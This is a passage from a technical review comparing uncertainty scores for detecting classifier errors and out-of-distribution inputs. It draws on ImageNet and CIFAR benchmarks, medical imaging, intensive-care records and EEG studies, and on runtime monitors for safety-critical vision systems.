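These figures depend on both the classifier's accuracy and how well the score ranks its errors. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, ConfidNet had a higher AUROC than dropout for detecting errors, but dropout had the lower AURC because training with it made the classifier more accurate. This result is therefore compatible with the ImageNet tests in which dropout consistently lowered the AUROC for detecting misclassifications.

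Mutual information did not have the advantage on new classes that its definition suggests. When a convolutional CIFAR-10 network received images of house numbers, mutual information had a worse AURC (453) than the average entropy of the single runs (429), which does not measure disagreement between them. For the CIFAR-100 network and the same house numbers, mutual information was slightly better, at 535 against 544.

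Jaeger and colleagues chose this protocol because they object to judging a detector by outlier labels when its purpose is to prevent classifier failures. People can disagree about whether an altered image of a known class is an outlier and still agree on whether the classifier mislabeled it. OOD tests also usually contain only new classes, so a detector can do well on them and still miss the failures that corrupted images cause. Jaeger and colleagues accept outlier labels in anomaly detection, where there may be no classifier.

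The objection is convincing when wrong labels are the only concern. It is weaker when an unfamiliar input matters in itself, for example because it shows that someone has replaced a camera, even if the classifier still labels it correctly. An engineer also cannot tell from a single failure measure whether to collect clearer images of known classes or add a new class.

### Hundreds of ImageNet classifiers

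Some benchmarks vary the network instead of the score. *Which models are innately best at uncertainty estimation?* compared 484 pretrained ImageNet classifiers, mostly using the maximum softmax probability as the score.

They preferred AUROC to AURC for ranking errors because AURC also depends on accuracy, so an accurate model can have a good AURC even if it ranks its errors poorly. As an example, they described two hypothetical models that forecast share prices. Model A is right 95% of the time and always has a confidence of 0.95. Model B is right only 40% of the time, but its confidence is 0.6 when it is right and 0.4 when it is wrong, so an investor who ignores every forecast with confidence below 0.6 never loses. Model A has the better (lower) AURC, at 0.05 against 0.23, but its AUROC is only 0.5, while model B's is 1.

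The same conflict can occur in real networks. EfficientNet-V2-XL, a large convolutional network, had better accuracy and a better AURC than one of the vision transformers. But no confidence threshold raised EfficientNet's accuracy above 95% on the images it kept, whereas the transformer exceeded 95% whenever it kept less than half of the images. AURC is suitable for choosing between complete systems, while AUROC is suitable for measuring how well confidence ranks correct predictions above wrong ones.

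Among training methods, knowledge distillation helped most with both tasks. It trains a network to imitate the outputs of a teacher network, and it improved the ranking of errors even when the teacher was much worse at ranking them. Galil and colleagues later studied the detection of unknown classes by comparing pairs of networks that differed only in the training method. Distillation gave the largest gains at most of the harder levels of their 11-level scale, but pretraining on ImageNet-21k gave larger gains at levels 0 to 3.

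Pretraining may affect the two tasks differently. In the study of 484 networks, it somewhat improved the detection of unknown classes up to level 6, but evidence from a small sample suggested that it might worsen the ranking of errors. The unknown classes came from ImageNet-21k, so networks pretrained on that collection had already seen them under their own labels. The results for those networks do not show how they would handle entirely new classes.

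Vision transformers did best on both tasks. *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* reports that one of them could reach 99% accuracy while keeping 47% of the ImageNet test images. Most of these transformers had been pretrained on ImageNet-21k, but a few without pretraining or strong data augmentation also ranked errors well, which suggests that the architecture explains the advantage. Several closely related transformer designs did not share it, however, and the researchers leave the reason open. In the text, they name the same transformer as the best at both tasks, but in a caption they name a different winner for each.

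Across all 484 networks, the AUROC for ranking errors and the AUROC for detecting unknown classes had a Spearman correlation of 0.43 (1 would mean that both tasks rank the networks identically). Among the vision transformers, it was 0.74. These correlations are compatible with the trade-offs found on single networks. A network with better features can do better on both tasks under a given score, but switching to another score on that network can still improve one task and worsen the other.

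Accuracy had almost no overall correlation with error ranking, though there were strong correlations within families of networks, positive in some and negative in others. Galil and colleagues found a correlation of 0.65 between accuracy and the detection of unknown classes in their larger set of 525 networks. Part of this correlation may arise because the OOD detection test penalises low confidence on misclassified known images, and more accurate networks misclassify fewer images. Among the most accurate fifth of the networks, the correlation between detection and accuracy fell to between 0.34 and 0.43, while the correlation between detection and error ranking was between 0.54 and 0.77.

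Among the 484 networks, choosing a temperature to improve calibration usually improved the ranking of errors too. The networks that benefited tended to have a temperature below 1, which enlarges the logits. That fits the FashionMNIST experiment, where shrinking the logits with a temperature of 100 made entropy much worse at detecting mistakes.

### Which uncertainty measure wins which task

A third group of benchmarks keeps the networks and their runs fixed and varies only the formula that turns several predictions into one number.

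*On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues, 2024) defines uncertainty as the cross-entropy −Σ_k p_k log q_k, where p is the prediction in use and q is the true distribution of labels. Since q is unknown, the ensemble's predictions must replace it. If the averaged prediction replaces both p and q, the formula gives predictive entropy. If it replaces only p, and each network's prediction replaces q in turn, the average of the results is a different score, which can be called the average cross-entropy.

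In the earlier two-run examples, predictive entropy and average cross-entropy are both 0.69 when both runs give each class a probability of 0.5. When one run gives 0.99 and 0.01 and the other gives 0.01 and 0.99, predictive entropy is still 0.69, but average cross-entropy rises to 2.31. Average cross-entropy is therefore high for ambiguous inputs and higher when runs confidently disagree.

Schweighofer and colleagues trained ensembles of ten networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, house numbers and Tiny ImageNet. They tested OOD detection on 16 pairs of training and OOD datasets. Predictive entropy and average cross-entropy had the highest average AUROC. A pure measure of disagreement came first in only one pair, Tiny ImageNet with house numbers.

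Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, reached the apparently opposite conclusion that mutual information is best for OOD detection. They build each measure from a loss function. The logarithmic loss gives predictive entropy as the total uncertainty and mutual information as the disagreement between runs. The Brier loss, which squares the errors in the probabilities, gives a squared disagreement. The zero–one loss, which counts wrong labels, gives a disagreement that is zero whenever all runs give the same label the highest probability, however much their confidence differs.

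The table shows both studies' results. To measure how well a score ranks errors, Schweighofer and colleagues report the average accuracy as the system goes from keeping every image to keeping only the most certain half, so higher is better. Hofman and colleagues report the average error rate over all levels of rejection, so lower is better.

| Study and task | Best measure | Other measures |
|---|---|---|
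| Schweighofer and colleagues, errors of the averaged prediction | Average cross-entropy, 90.30% | Predictive entropy 90.23%, mutual information 90.07% |
| Schweighofer and colleagues, errors of one network | Cross-entropy between that network and the others, 88.24% | Predictive entropy 88.12%, mutual information 88.12%, the network's own entropy 87.50% |
| Hofman and colleagues, errors on forest data | One minus the top averaged probability, 0.204 | Predictive entropy 0.234, mutual information 0.276 |
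| Hofman and colleagues, OOD inputs for CIFAR-10 networks | Mutual information, AUROC 0.829 to 0.872 | Squared disagreement lower by 0.004 to 0.013, label disagreement lower by 0.037 to 0.134 |

Hofman and colleagues found that mutual information detected OOD inputs better than the two other measures of disagreement in all 23 comparisons, which covered three training sets and used dropout, ensembles and Laplace approximations. Schweighofer and colleagues found that predictive entropy did better than mutual information on average. These findings are compatible because Hofman and colleagues did not include predictive entropy in their comparisons.

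That result doesn't always hold either. Disagreement was clearly better than total uncertainty in three of the six dataset pairs that Malinin and colleagues tested with ensembles of 100 networks. Schweighofer and colleagues suggest that their own datasets may contain little noise, which is similar to how Malinin and colleagues explained close results. The drift towards a constant prediction could also contribute. If an unfamiliar image moves every network in the ensemble towards equal probabilities, predictive entropy rises but disagreement does not.

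The kind of shift also mattered. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, Schweighofer and colleagues found that disagreement detected intermediate corruption better than total uncertainty did, and that the measures performed equally well on the strongest corruption. These images keep their original class, so they would not count as OOD under OpenOOD's convention.

In the ensembles, the leading measures ranked errors almost equally well. For the averaged prediction, average cross-entropy beat predictive entropy by 0.07 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.05 over five runs. Matching the measure to the network that makes the prediction had a larger effect. When the average of all ten networks supplied the label, the entropy of one network reached only 89.20%, about a percentage point below the best score.

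Hofman and colleagues also prove why no single formula can be best in every case. To minimise the average loss on the inputs it keeps, a system should rank inputs by their expected loss. If every wrong label carries the same loss, this means ranking by the chance of error, which is estimated as one minus the top averaged probability. This is Chow's rule again. If the loss is logarithmic, the estimate of expected loss is predictive entropy. Their experiments with random forests (collections of decision trees) on two tables of data support the rule for wrong labels. For the logarithmic loss, predictive entropy did marginally worse than the Brier version on both tables, at 0.916 against 0.915 and 0.736 against 0.734, but these gaps are far smaller than the variation between runs.

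*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, NeurIPS 2024) tests whether different measures capture different kinds of uncertainty. Hofman and colleagues cite it as evidence that different tasks may need different measures, and that the method used to generate several predictions can substantially change the results. Schweighofer and colleagues followed its approach of checking how similarly two measures rank the same inputs. Many of their measures ranked CIFAR-10 test images in nearly the same order, but most of the correlations between rankings were low on OOD photographs of scenes. Agreement between two measures on familiar images therefore doesn't guarantee that they will agree on unfamiliar ones.

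### Errors, unfamiliarity and reproducibility

Many OOD detectors compare the features of a new image with those of a stored set of reference images. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Verdict Instability of OOD Scores under Reference Resampling*, estimate how much a detector's score would change if that set had contained different images from the same source. They redraw the set 200 times by sampling at random from the original, recompute the score each time, and call the standard deviation of these scores the verdict instability.

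The detector they analyse relies mainly on the distance to the nearest class average. Its instability is approximately σ/√n, where n is the number of reference images in the class nearest to the new image and σ is the spread of their features in the direction of that image. A second term applies to some images. If σ is 2, the instability is 0.1 with 400 reference images and 0.4 with 25. If an image's score is 0.2 from the threshold, the chance that another reference set would put it on the other side is then 2% with 400 reference images and 31% with 25.

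Lee and Kang distinguish this from the two quantities that OOD scores usually stand for, the likelihood that the classifier is wrong and the unfamiliarity of the input. A reproducible verdict can be wrong, and a very unfamiliar image can have a stable verdict. Reference features usually vary a lot in a few directions and little in the others. Far OOD images tend to lie in the directions with little variation, where a new reference set would barely move the class average.

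They then used several scores to decide which inputs to reject. For each dataset, the table compares the result with random rejection. The first column gives the change in average instability of the remaining inputs, and the second gives the change in the classifier's error rate on them. Both figures are averages over a range of thresholds, and a negative change is an improvement.

| Score used for rejection | CIFAR-100, instability | CIFAR-100, errors | ImageNet, instability | ImageNet, errors |
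|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of nearest neighbours | −7.0% | +29% | −8.8% | +16% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | −5.6% | +27% | −6.8% | +17% |
| Energy | +2.0% | −54% | +3.0% | −33% |
| Maximum softmax probability | +2.3% | −67% | +1.9% | −38% |
| Mahalanobis distance | +3.9% | −23% | +3.2% | −26% |

Rejecting inputs by either of the two scores that estimate a local spread made the remaining predictions more reproducible than random rejection did, but removed fewer errors. The three standard scores removed more errors than random rejection but left predictions that were less reproducible. The two rankings were not exact opposites, since the Mahalanobis distance was the worst score for reproducibility but only the third best for errors. The effects also differed in size. On CIFAR-100, rejecting by softmax probability raised the instability measure by 2.3% compared with random rejection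 and cut the error measure by two thirds.

The reversal is between how well scores detect errors and how reproducible the verdicts are. Neither column measures OOD detection, so the table is not evidence that a score good at finding errors must be poor at finding unfamiliar inputs. Lee and Kang measured the instability of one detector and compared all the scores with it, so they did not test how stable the energy score's own verdicts are, for example. On an unbalanced set of skin images, energy and softmax probability also reduced instability, which Lee and Kang attribute to the way logits reflect how common each class is.

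### How the choice of OOD images changes the ranking

In the CIFAR-100 results of Jaeger and colleagues, the transformer's softmax score does better than the Mahalanobis distance when the OOD images are house numbers, and worse when they are from Tiny ImageNet. Averaged over all three sets of new classes, the distance does better, with 304 against 316 for softmax (lower is better). Adding several more datasets like house numbers to the benchmark could reverse that ranking, even with the same network and scores.

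Hofman and colleagues' results include an even larger reversal between squared disagreement and label disagreement, both computed for the same ImageNet network with dropout. On ImageNet-O, a collection of difficult new classes, squared disagreement had the higher AUROC, at 0.688 versus 0.550. On house numbers, label disagreement did better, at 0.857 versus 0.580. Hofman and colleagues caution that an AUROC for OOD detection reflects both the measure and the particular kind of shift, so they do not claim that mutual information always succeeds.

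Rankings can even change from one class to the next. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) lists results separately for individual OOD classes. Of the 22 entries it compares, one scored 17% on a species of bug and 72% on the mbira, a thumb piano, while another scored 67% and 6%. An average over many classes doesn't show these reversals, and its value depends on how many insects and musical instruments the dataset contains.

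Some OOD sets also bias comparisons between networks by design. ImageNet-O contains images selected as difficult according to the softmax confidence of one network, ResNet-50. Galil and colleagues found that all 524 other networks they tested did better on ImageNet-O than ResNet-50. Almost any replacement for ResNet-50 would therefore look like an improvement on that dataset.

Their own benchmark avoids this problem by choosing OOD classes separately for each network, as it does for each score. Most of the OOD classes appeared at every difficulty level for at least one network, so a class that is hard for one network can be easy for another.

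With the softmax score, the best networks ranked similarly across levels of difficulty. The effects of changing the score were less predictable. ODIN, which combines a high temperature with small changes to the image, improved the AUROC of one large vision transformer by 0.4% at the easiest level and by 9% at the hardest, but made some other networks worse. Using the largest logit instead of the softmax probability harmed most networks but improved the same transformer by 10.6%, so testing a score on one network doesn't show whether it will help others.

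A method with adjustable settings can also rank low because it was run with the defaults, or high because someone tuned it on images resembling the test set. Galil and colleagues did not optimise ODIN's settings for the transformer, and they note that it might overtake the largest logit with suitable settings. Franc and colleagues compared two ways to combine scores and tuned both on the test data.

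Differences in training can affect detection more than the choice of score does. Hofman and colleagues used an ensemble of five CIFAR-10 networks to detect images of house numbers. Mutual information gave an AUROC of 0.872, only 0.004 higher than squared disagreement. Apostolopoulou and colleagues reported 0.956 on the same two datasets with a single plain network. A ranking of scores on weaker networks may therefore not hold on better ones.

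Repeating the training does not remove these uncertainties. Schweighofer and colleagues report standard deviations over five runs, and Hofman and colleagues over three, but these describe how much the results vary with new random weights or samples, not with a new choice of datasets. Schweighofer and colleagues' 16 pairs are also not independent tests, because they come from only four training sets and most of the datasets appear in several pairs. Galil and colleagues recommend choosing the network and the score together, at the level of difficulty that matters for the application. An entertainment product might need good results only at a medium level, while a medical system might need them on the unknown classes that are hardest to detect.

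## Evidence from medical and other applied data

Most benchmarks described so far use photographs of everyday objects as both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. In a hospital, an unfamiliar input is more likely to be data from a patient whose group is missing from the training data, or a scan from a different machine. With medical datasets, researchers can test whether a classifier's predictions get worse on such inputs.

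### Errors on medical images

Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022), in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, tested how well nine confidence scores detect errors on six sets of images: colon tissue, kidney cells, CT slices of organs, chest X-rays, breast ultrasound scans and photographs of the retina. The scores included the softmax probability of the predicted label and scores based on dropout, ensembles, a Laplace approximation and ConfidNet.

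No other score consistently beat the softmax baseline. The scores could detect some errors on every dataset, with AUROCs above 0.75. But at a threshold that flagged 20% of correct predictions as errors, they still missed a very large share of the actual errors on most datasets.

Bernhardt and colleagues trained the networks for all the scores with dropout and left it on at test time only for the dropout score, so their comparison isolates the effect of test-time dropout. Averaging ten runs barely changed accuracy, which stayed at 90.2% on CT slices and fell from 83.8% to 83.2% on colon tissue. It also didn't consistently improve error detection, whether they used the averaged softmax probability as the score or, on the four datasets with more than two classes, predictive entropy. Using more than ten runs brought no notable improvement. In the ImageNet tests by Galil and colleagues, entropy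 computed with dropout was consistently worse than softmax at detecting errors, so neither study supports using dropout to rank errors.

Bernhardt and colleagues also conclude that better OOD detection doesn't necessarily mean better error detection. Their evidence is indirect, because they took the scores' OOD performance from earlier studies and did not measure it on medical images. DUQ, a method known for good OOD detection, produced a much less accurate classifier than the baseline on the ultrasound scans (56% against 74%), so its results there are weak evidence of how its score would rank a good classifier's errors.

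### Patients missing from the training data

In *Trust Issues*, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) tested OOD detection on health records. They trained models on MIMIC-III, a dataset from one hospital in Boston, and on eICU, which covers many hospitals in the United States. The models used data from a patient's first 48 hours in intensive care to predict whether the patient would die in hospital.

The researchers worked with medical professionals to choose patient groups that a real training set might lack. The groups were newborns, men, women, Black patients, white patients, elective admissions, emergency admissions and patients with particular diagnoses, such as epilepsy or thyroid disorders. The researchers removed one group at a time from the training data and tested whether a model's uncertainty distinguished that group from other patients.

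Ulmer and colleagues tested methods including single networks, dropout, three kinds of ensemble and a Bayesian neural network. They also tested two models that ignore the outcome and learn only what typical records look like. One was an autoencoder, which flags records that it reconstructs poorly.

Newborns were the only group the methods detected. Dropout failed on the other groups whether the score was predictive entropy, mutual information or the standard deviation between runs. The two models of typical records also failed, though less badly. Newborns differed significantly from the other patients on 70% of the features, more than any other group in MIMIC-III. But elective admissions differed on 64% and still went undetected, so differing on many features was not enough for a group to be detected.

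Whether these failures matter depends on how well the models predict deaths in each group. For Black patients, most models had an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85 for predicting death, about the same as for patients in general. For emergency admissions, it was only 0.71 to 0.75. For newborns, it was 0.34 to 0.38 for most models, which is worse than guessing. The methods detected newborns, for whom the predictions were useless, but missed emergency admissions, for whom the predictions were clearly worse than usual.

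Emergency admissions made up 87% of the stays in MIMIC-III, so removing them left only 13% for training. The shortage of data could explain part of the drop in performance.

Ulmer and colleagues also imitated corrupted records by multiplying one feature by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000. As the factor grew, the AUROC for detecting these records fell to well below 0.5 for most classifiers. The ReLU theorems describe this behaviour, and a faulty device or a misplaced decimal point could cause such corruption. The AUROC did not fall this way for the anchored ensemble, the Bayesian network or the two models of typical records. However, the Bayesian network predicted deaths poorly, with an AUROC of 0.63 on MIMIC-III against 0.85 for an ordinary network.

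A final test used each dataset as OOD data for models trained on the other. The models of typical records did best. Dropout did slightly better than an ordinary network when trained on MIMIC-III and tested on eICU, but not when the datasets were swapped. A plot of the two datasets showed almost no overlap. Most networks trained on one still predicted deaths in the other with an AUROC of 0.87, so a perfect OOD detector would have rejected all these useful predictions.

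### Detectors developed on photographs

*OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 OOD detectors first evaluated on natural images. The detectors performed poorly even after being retuned on medical images, including OOD examples, so unsuitable settings are unlikely to be the reason.

They trained one classifier to recognise dividing cells in tumour tissue, another to recognise surgical instruments in videos of gallbladder operations, and a third to distinguish Alzheimer's disease from normal cognition in brain scans. The near OOD inputs included other types of tumour, other kinds of surgery, and brain scans of patients with strokes. The table gives the AUROC for near OOD inputs. ViM combines the logits with a measure of how far an image's features deviate in directions where the training features hardly vary.

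| Score | Tumour cells | Surgical instruments | Brain scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViM | 0.627 | 0.811 | 0.984 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.632 | 0.765 | 0.962 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.559 | 0.502 | 0.535 |
| Dropout | 0.558 | 0.501 | 0.532 |
| Energy | 0.569 | 0.402 | 0.494 |

Scores that used the features generally did better than those that used only logits or probabilities. The difference was very large for brain scans but small for tumour cells, where no score in the table did well. Dropout performed almost the same as the ordinary softmax output.

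On ImageNet, by contrast, scores based on logits or probabilities tended to do better. Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that medical datasets have less varied images and fewer classes, which may produce more compact features. They leave this explanation for future research.

The instrument classifier's average softmax confidence was 79% when it labelled a familiar image "grasper", but 94% when it gave that label to images of robotic instruments from kidney operations on pigs. Most of these unfamiliar images had features close to those of real graspers. On this dataset, the scores based on logits or probabilities had an average AUROC of 0.34, so they usually ranked the unfamiliar instruments as less suspect than the familiar ones.

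One detector did much better than those in the table, with an average AUROC of 0.961. It combines Mahalanobis distances from many layers of the network, using weights learned from familiar and OOD examples. Gutbrod and colleagues warn that its results may be misleading. The detector was almost perfect when the tumour type, species, scanner and institution all changed, but did much worse when only the tumour type changed. Its high average may therefore come largely from recognising different equipment, which would not help it detect a new disease scanned on the usual machine.

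### Two tests in sequence

A classifier can fail because an input is ambiguous or because it is unfamiliar, so a system could test for each separately. Bomatter and Gouk (2026) tried this on EEGs, recordings of the brain's electrical activity, in *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*. Their classifier labelled two-second segments as normal or abnormal, using a dataset of recordings from more than 2,300 people. They created OOD inputs by altering the test recordings, for example by swapping channels, filtering out some frequencies or using the wrong sampling rate.

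For OOD detection, they used Signal in the Noise (SITN), a method they had developed with a colleague. It relies on a second network, trained without labels to turn random Gaussian noise into realistic recordings. When run in reverse, this network should turn a familiar recording back into values that look like Gaussian noise. SITN flags a recording if the resulting values don't look like Gaussian noise.

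When the sampling rate was twice the classifier's intended rate, SITN detected the altered segments with an AUROC of 0.989. The maximum softmax probability scored 0.383, so the classifier tended to be more confident on the altered segments than on the originals. But among unaltered segments, the softmax score was much better than SITN at detecting wrong predictions.

Bomatter and Gouk then built a system that accepts a prediction only if the segment passes both tests. They set the SITN threshold to flag about 1% of familiar segments. They also calibrated the softmax probabilities and rejected any prediction with less than a 60% chance of being correct. Neither threshold required OOD examples. In the table, coverage is the share of segments whose predictions the system accepts, and accuracy is the share of accepted predictions that are correct. The mixed data contain the unaltered segments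 and copies with the wrong sampling rate.

| Test used | Coverage, unaltered | Accuracy, unaltered | Coverage, mixed | Accuracy, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 80.5% | 100% | 67.5% |
| SITN | 98.5% | 80.8% | 49.5% | 80.7% |
| Softmax | 88.1% | 83.8% | 89.2% | 69.3% |
| Both | 86.9% | 84.1% | 43.7% | 84.1% |

With one altered copy per segment, these figures imply that the classifier was right on only 54.5% of the altered segments, where guessing would give 50%. SITN rejected about 99.5% of the altered segments but hardly improved accuracy on the unaltered ones. The softmax test accepted about 90% of the altered segments but improved accuracy on the unaltered ones. The tests removed different failures, so using both gave the highest accuracy. A segment has to pass both, so their order doesn't affect which predictions the system accepts.

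On the mixed data, adding the second test to SITN rejected another 5.8% of all segments, and the classifier had labelled slightly more than half of these correctly. Whether the second test is worth adding depends on how the harm from a wrong label compares with the cost of having a person read the recording.

The benefit of the first test depends on how common OOD inputs are. If only 1% of segments had the wrong sampling rate, accuracy calculated from the same figures would be 83.5% with the softmax test alone and 84.1% with both tests. The wrong sampling rate was also an easy case for SITN. Its AUROC was 0.754 when Bomatter and Gouk swapped only two channels and 0.604 when they filtered out frequencies below 2 Hz, so the first test would miss more of these recordings.

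Li, Sha and colleagues also use two thresholds, but one of their measures uses the pair that gives the best result on the test data. Either threshold can be set low enough to accept everything, so by that measure two scores can never do worse than one. Bomatter and Gouk fixed their thresholds using only familiar data, so their result is a better guide to what a deployed system could achieve, at least for this kind of alteration.

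### Realism and control

The health records contain groups that a hospital might encounter, but these groups differ from other patients in many ways at once. Removing a group also shrinks the training set. In the tumour data, images of a new tumour type often come from a new scanner too. It is therefore hard to tell which difference a detector responds to, or which one makes the classifier fail.

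The EEG study is more controlled but less realistic. Each altered segment has an unaltered original, so any difference in accuracy must come from the alteration. Recordings from another hospital would differ in several ways, and Bomatter and Gouk found it unclear whether a second EEG dataset should count as OOD.

These medical studies all use archived data with known labels rather than systems in use, so they cannot measure how often unfamiliar patients would arrive, or whether a doctor who receives a flagged case would make a better decision. Bernhardt and colleagues point out that incorrect predictions can mislead even experts. They advise hospitals to use local data to validate any conclusions drawn from their tests.

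### What a monitor should reject

A runtime monitor checks a classifier's predictions during use. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that a monitor should accept every input the classifier labels correctly, even an unfamiliar one, and reject the rest. They see OOD detection as a substitute for this goal, and an unnecessary one in tests, where researchers know the true labels and can count the errors directly. Jaeger and colleagues object to outlier labels on similar grounds.

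One of their arguments is that "out-of-distribution" (OOD) has no clear boundary. When they brightened CIFAR-10 images in three steps, a network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. After the first step, the images were visibly different, but the network still labelled most of them correctly. An OOD detector that rejected all of these images would discard many correct predictions, as would one that rejected all the records from another hospital.

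An OOD detector also misses the classifier's errors on familiar inputs. Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect OOD detector by using the true source of each image. In tests with new classes, it typically missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors. The share would be much larger if new classes were rare. If a classifier with a 6.3% error rate on familiar images received 9,900 of them and 100 images from new classes, a perfect OOD detector would catch the 100 new images but miss about 624 errors on familiar ones, or 86% of all errors.

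One reply is that correctness is undefined for unknown classes. If an instrument classifier has no label for a new tool, there is no right label to compare its answer with. Guérin and colleagues count every such prediction as an error, since the classifier cannot be correct, and Li, Sha and colleagues do the same. But a monitor that follows this convention still needs some form of OOD detection to recognise new classes. The disagreement is then mainly about known classes in unfamiliar conditions.

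One argument for rejecting OOD inputs even when the classifier gets them right is that a correct prediction may be luck. The classifier was right on 54.5% of the EEG segments with the wrong sampling rate, and the ideal monitor of Guérin and colleagues would accept all of those correct predictions. But a coin toss would be right almost as often, so a hospital would have good reason to reject even the correct ones. *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* (2018) makes the related argument that, without further assumptions, a network's outputs on OOD inputs can be arbitrarily bad, so any limit on its error rate requires in-distribution inputs.

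The luck objection is strong against judging single predictions, but weaker against judging the chance of error. A monitor that correctly estimated the classifier's chance of error on these segments at 45% would reject them, including those the classifier got right. Luck also cannot explain an AUROC of 0.87 on tens of thousands of intensive care stays from other hospitals. Ulmer and colleagues could calculate that AUROC only because they knew which patients had died. A hospital that has just installed a model has no such outcomes yet, so it has reason to treat unfamiliar records with caution, even if the predictions later prove accurate.

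A small experiment by Bomatter and Gouk shows a problem with each kind of score. They trained a classifier on one person's EEGs and tested it on eight other people. SITN clearly separated all eight from the first person, although the classifier was more accurate on two of them than on the first person. Softmax confidence was highest for those two, but third highest for someone on whom the classifier did worse than chance.

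Guérin and two of his co-authors have since worked with Dario, Chenevier and others on a system that uses both criteria. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier et al., 2026) describes three monitors placed in series around a network that finds runways in images taken during landing. The first checks whether the aircraft's position and angle are within the range the system was designed for. The second compares properties of the image, such as brightness, with those of the training images. The third compares features from the last layer before the network's output with those recorded for correct detections in training. An image that fails the first check never reaches the network, even if the network would have found the runway.

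In another proposal for aircraft landing, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026), a monitor discards a prediction if the network's internal representation lacks the features the prediction should depend on. The monitor could reject a prediction that is correct only by chance, even when the image looks ordinary and the output is confident.
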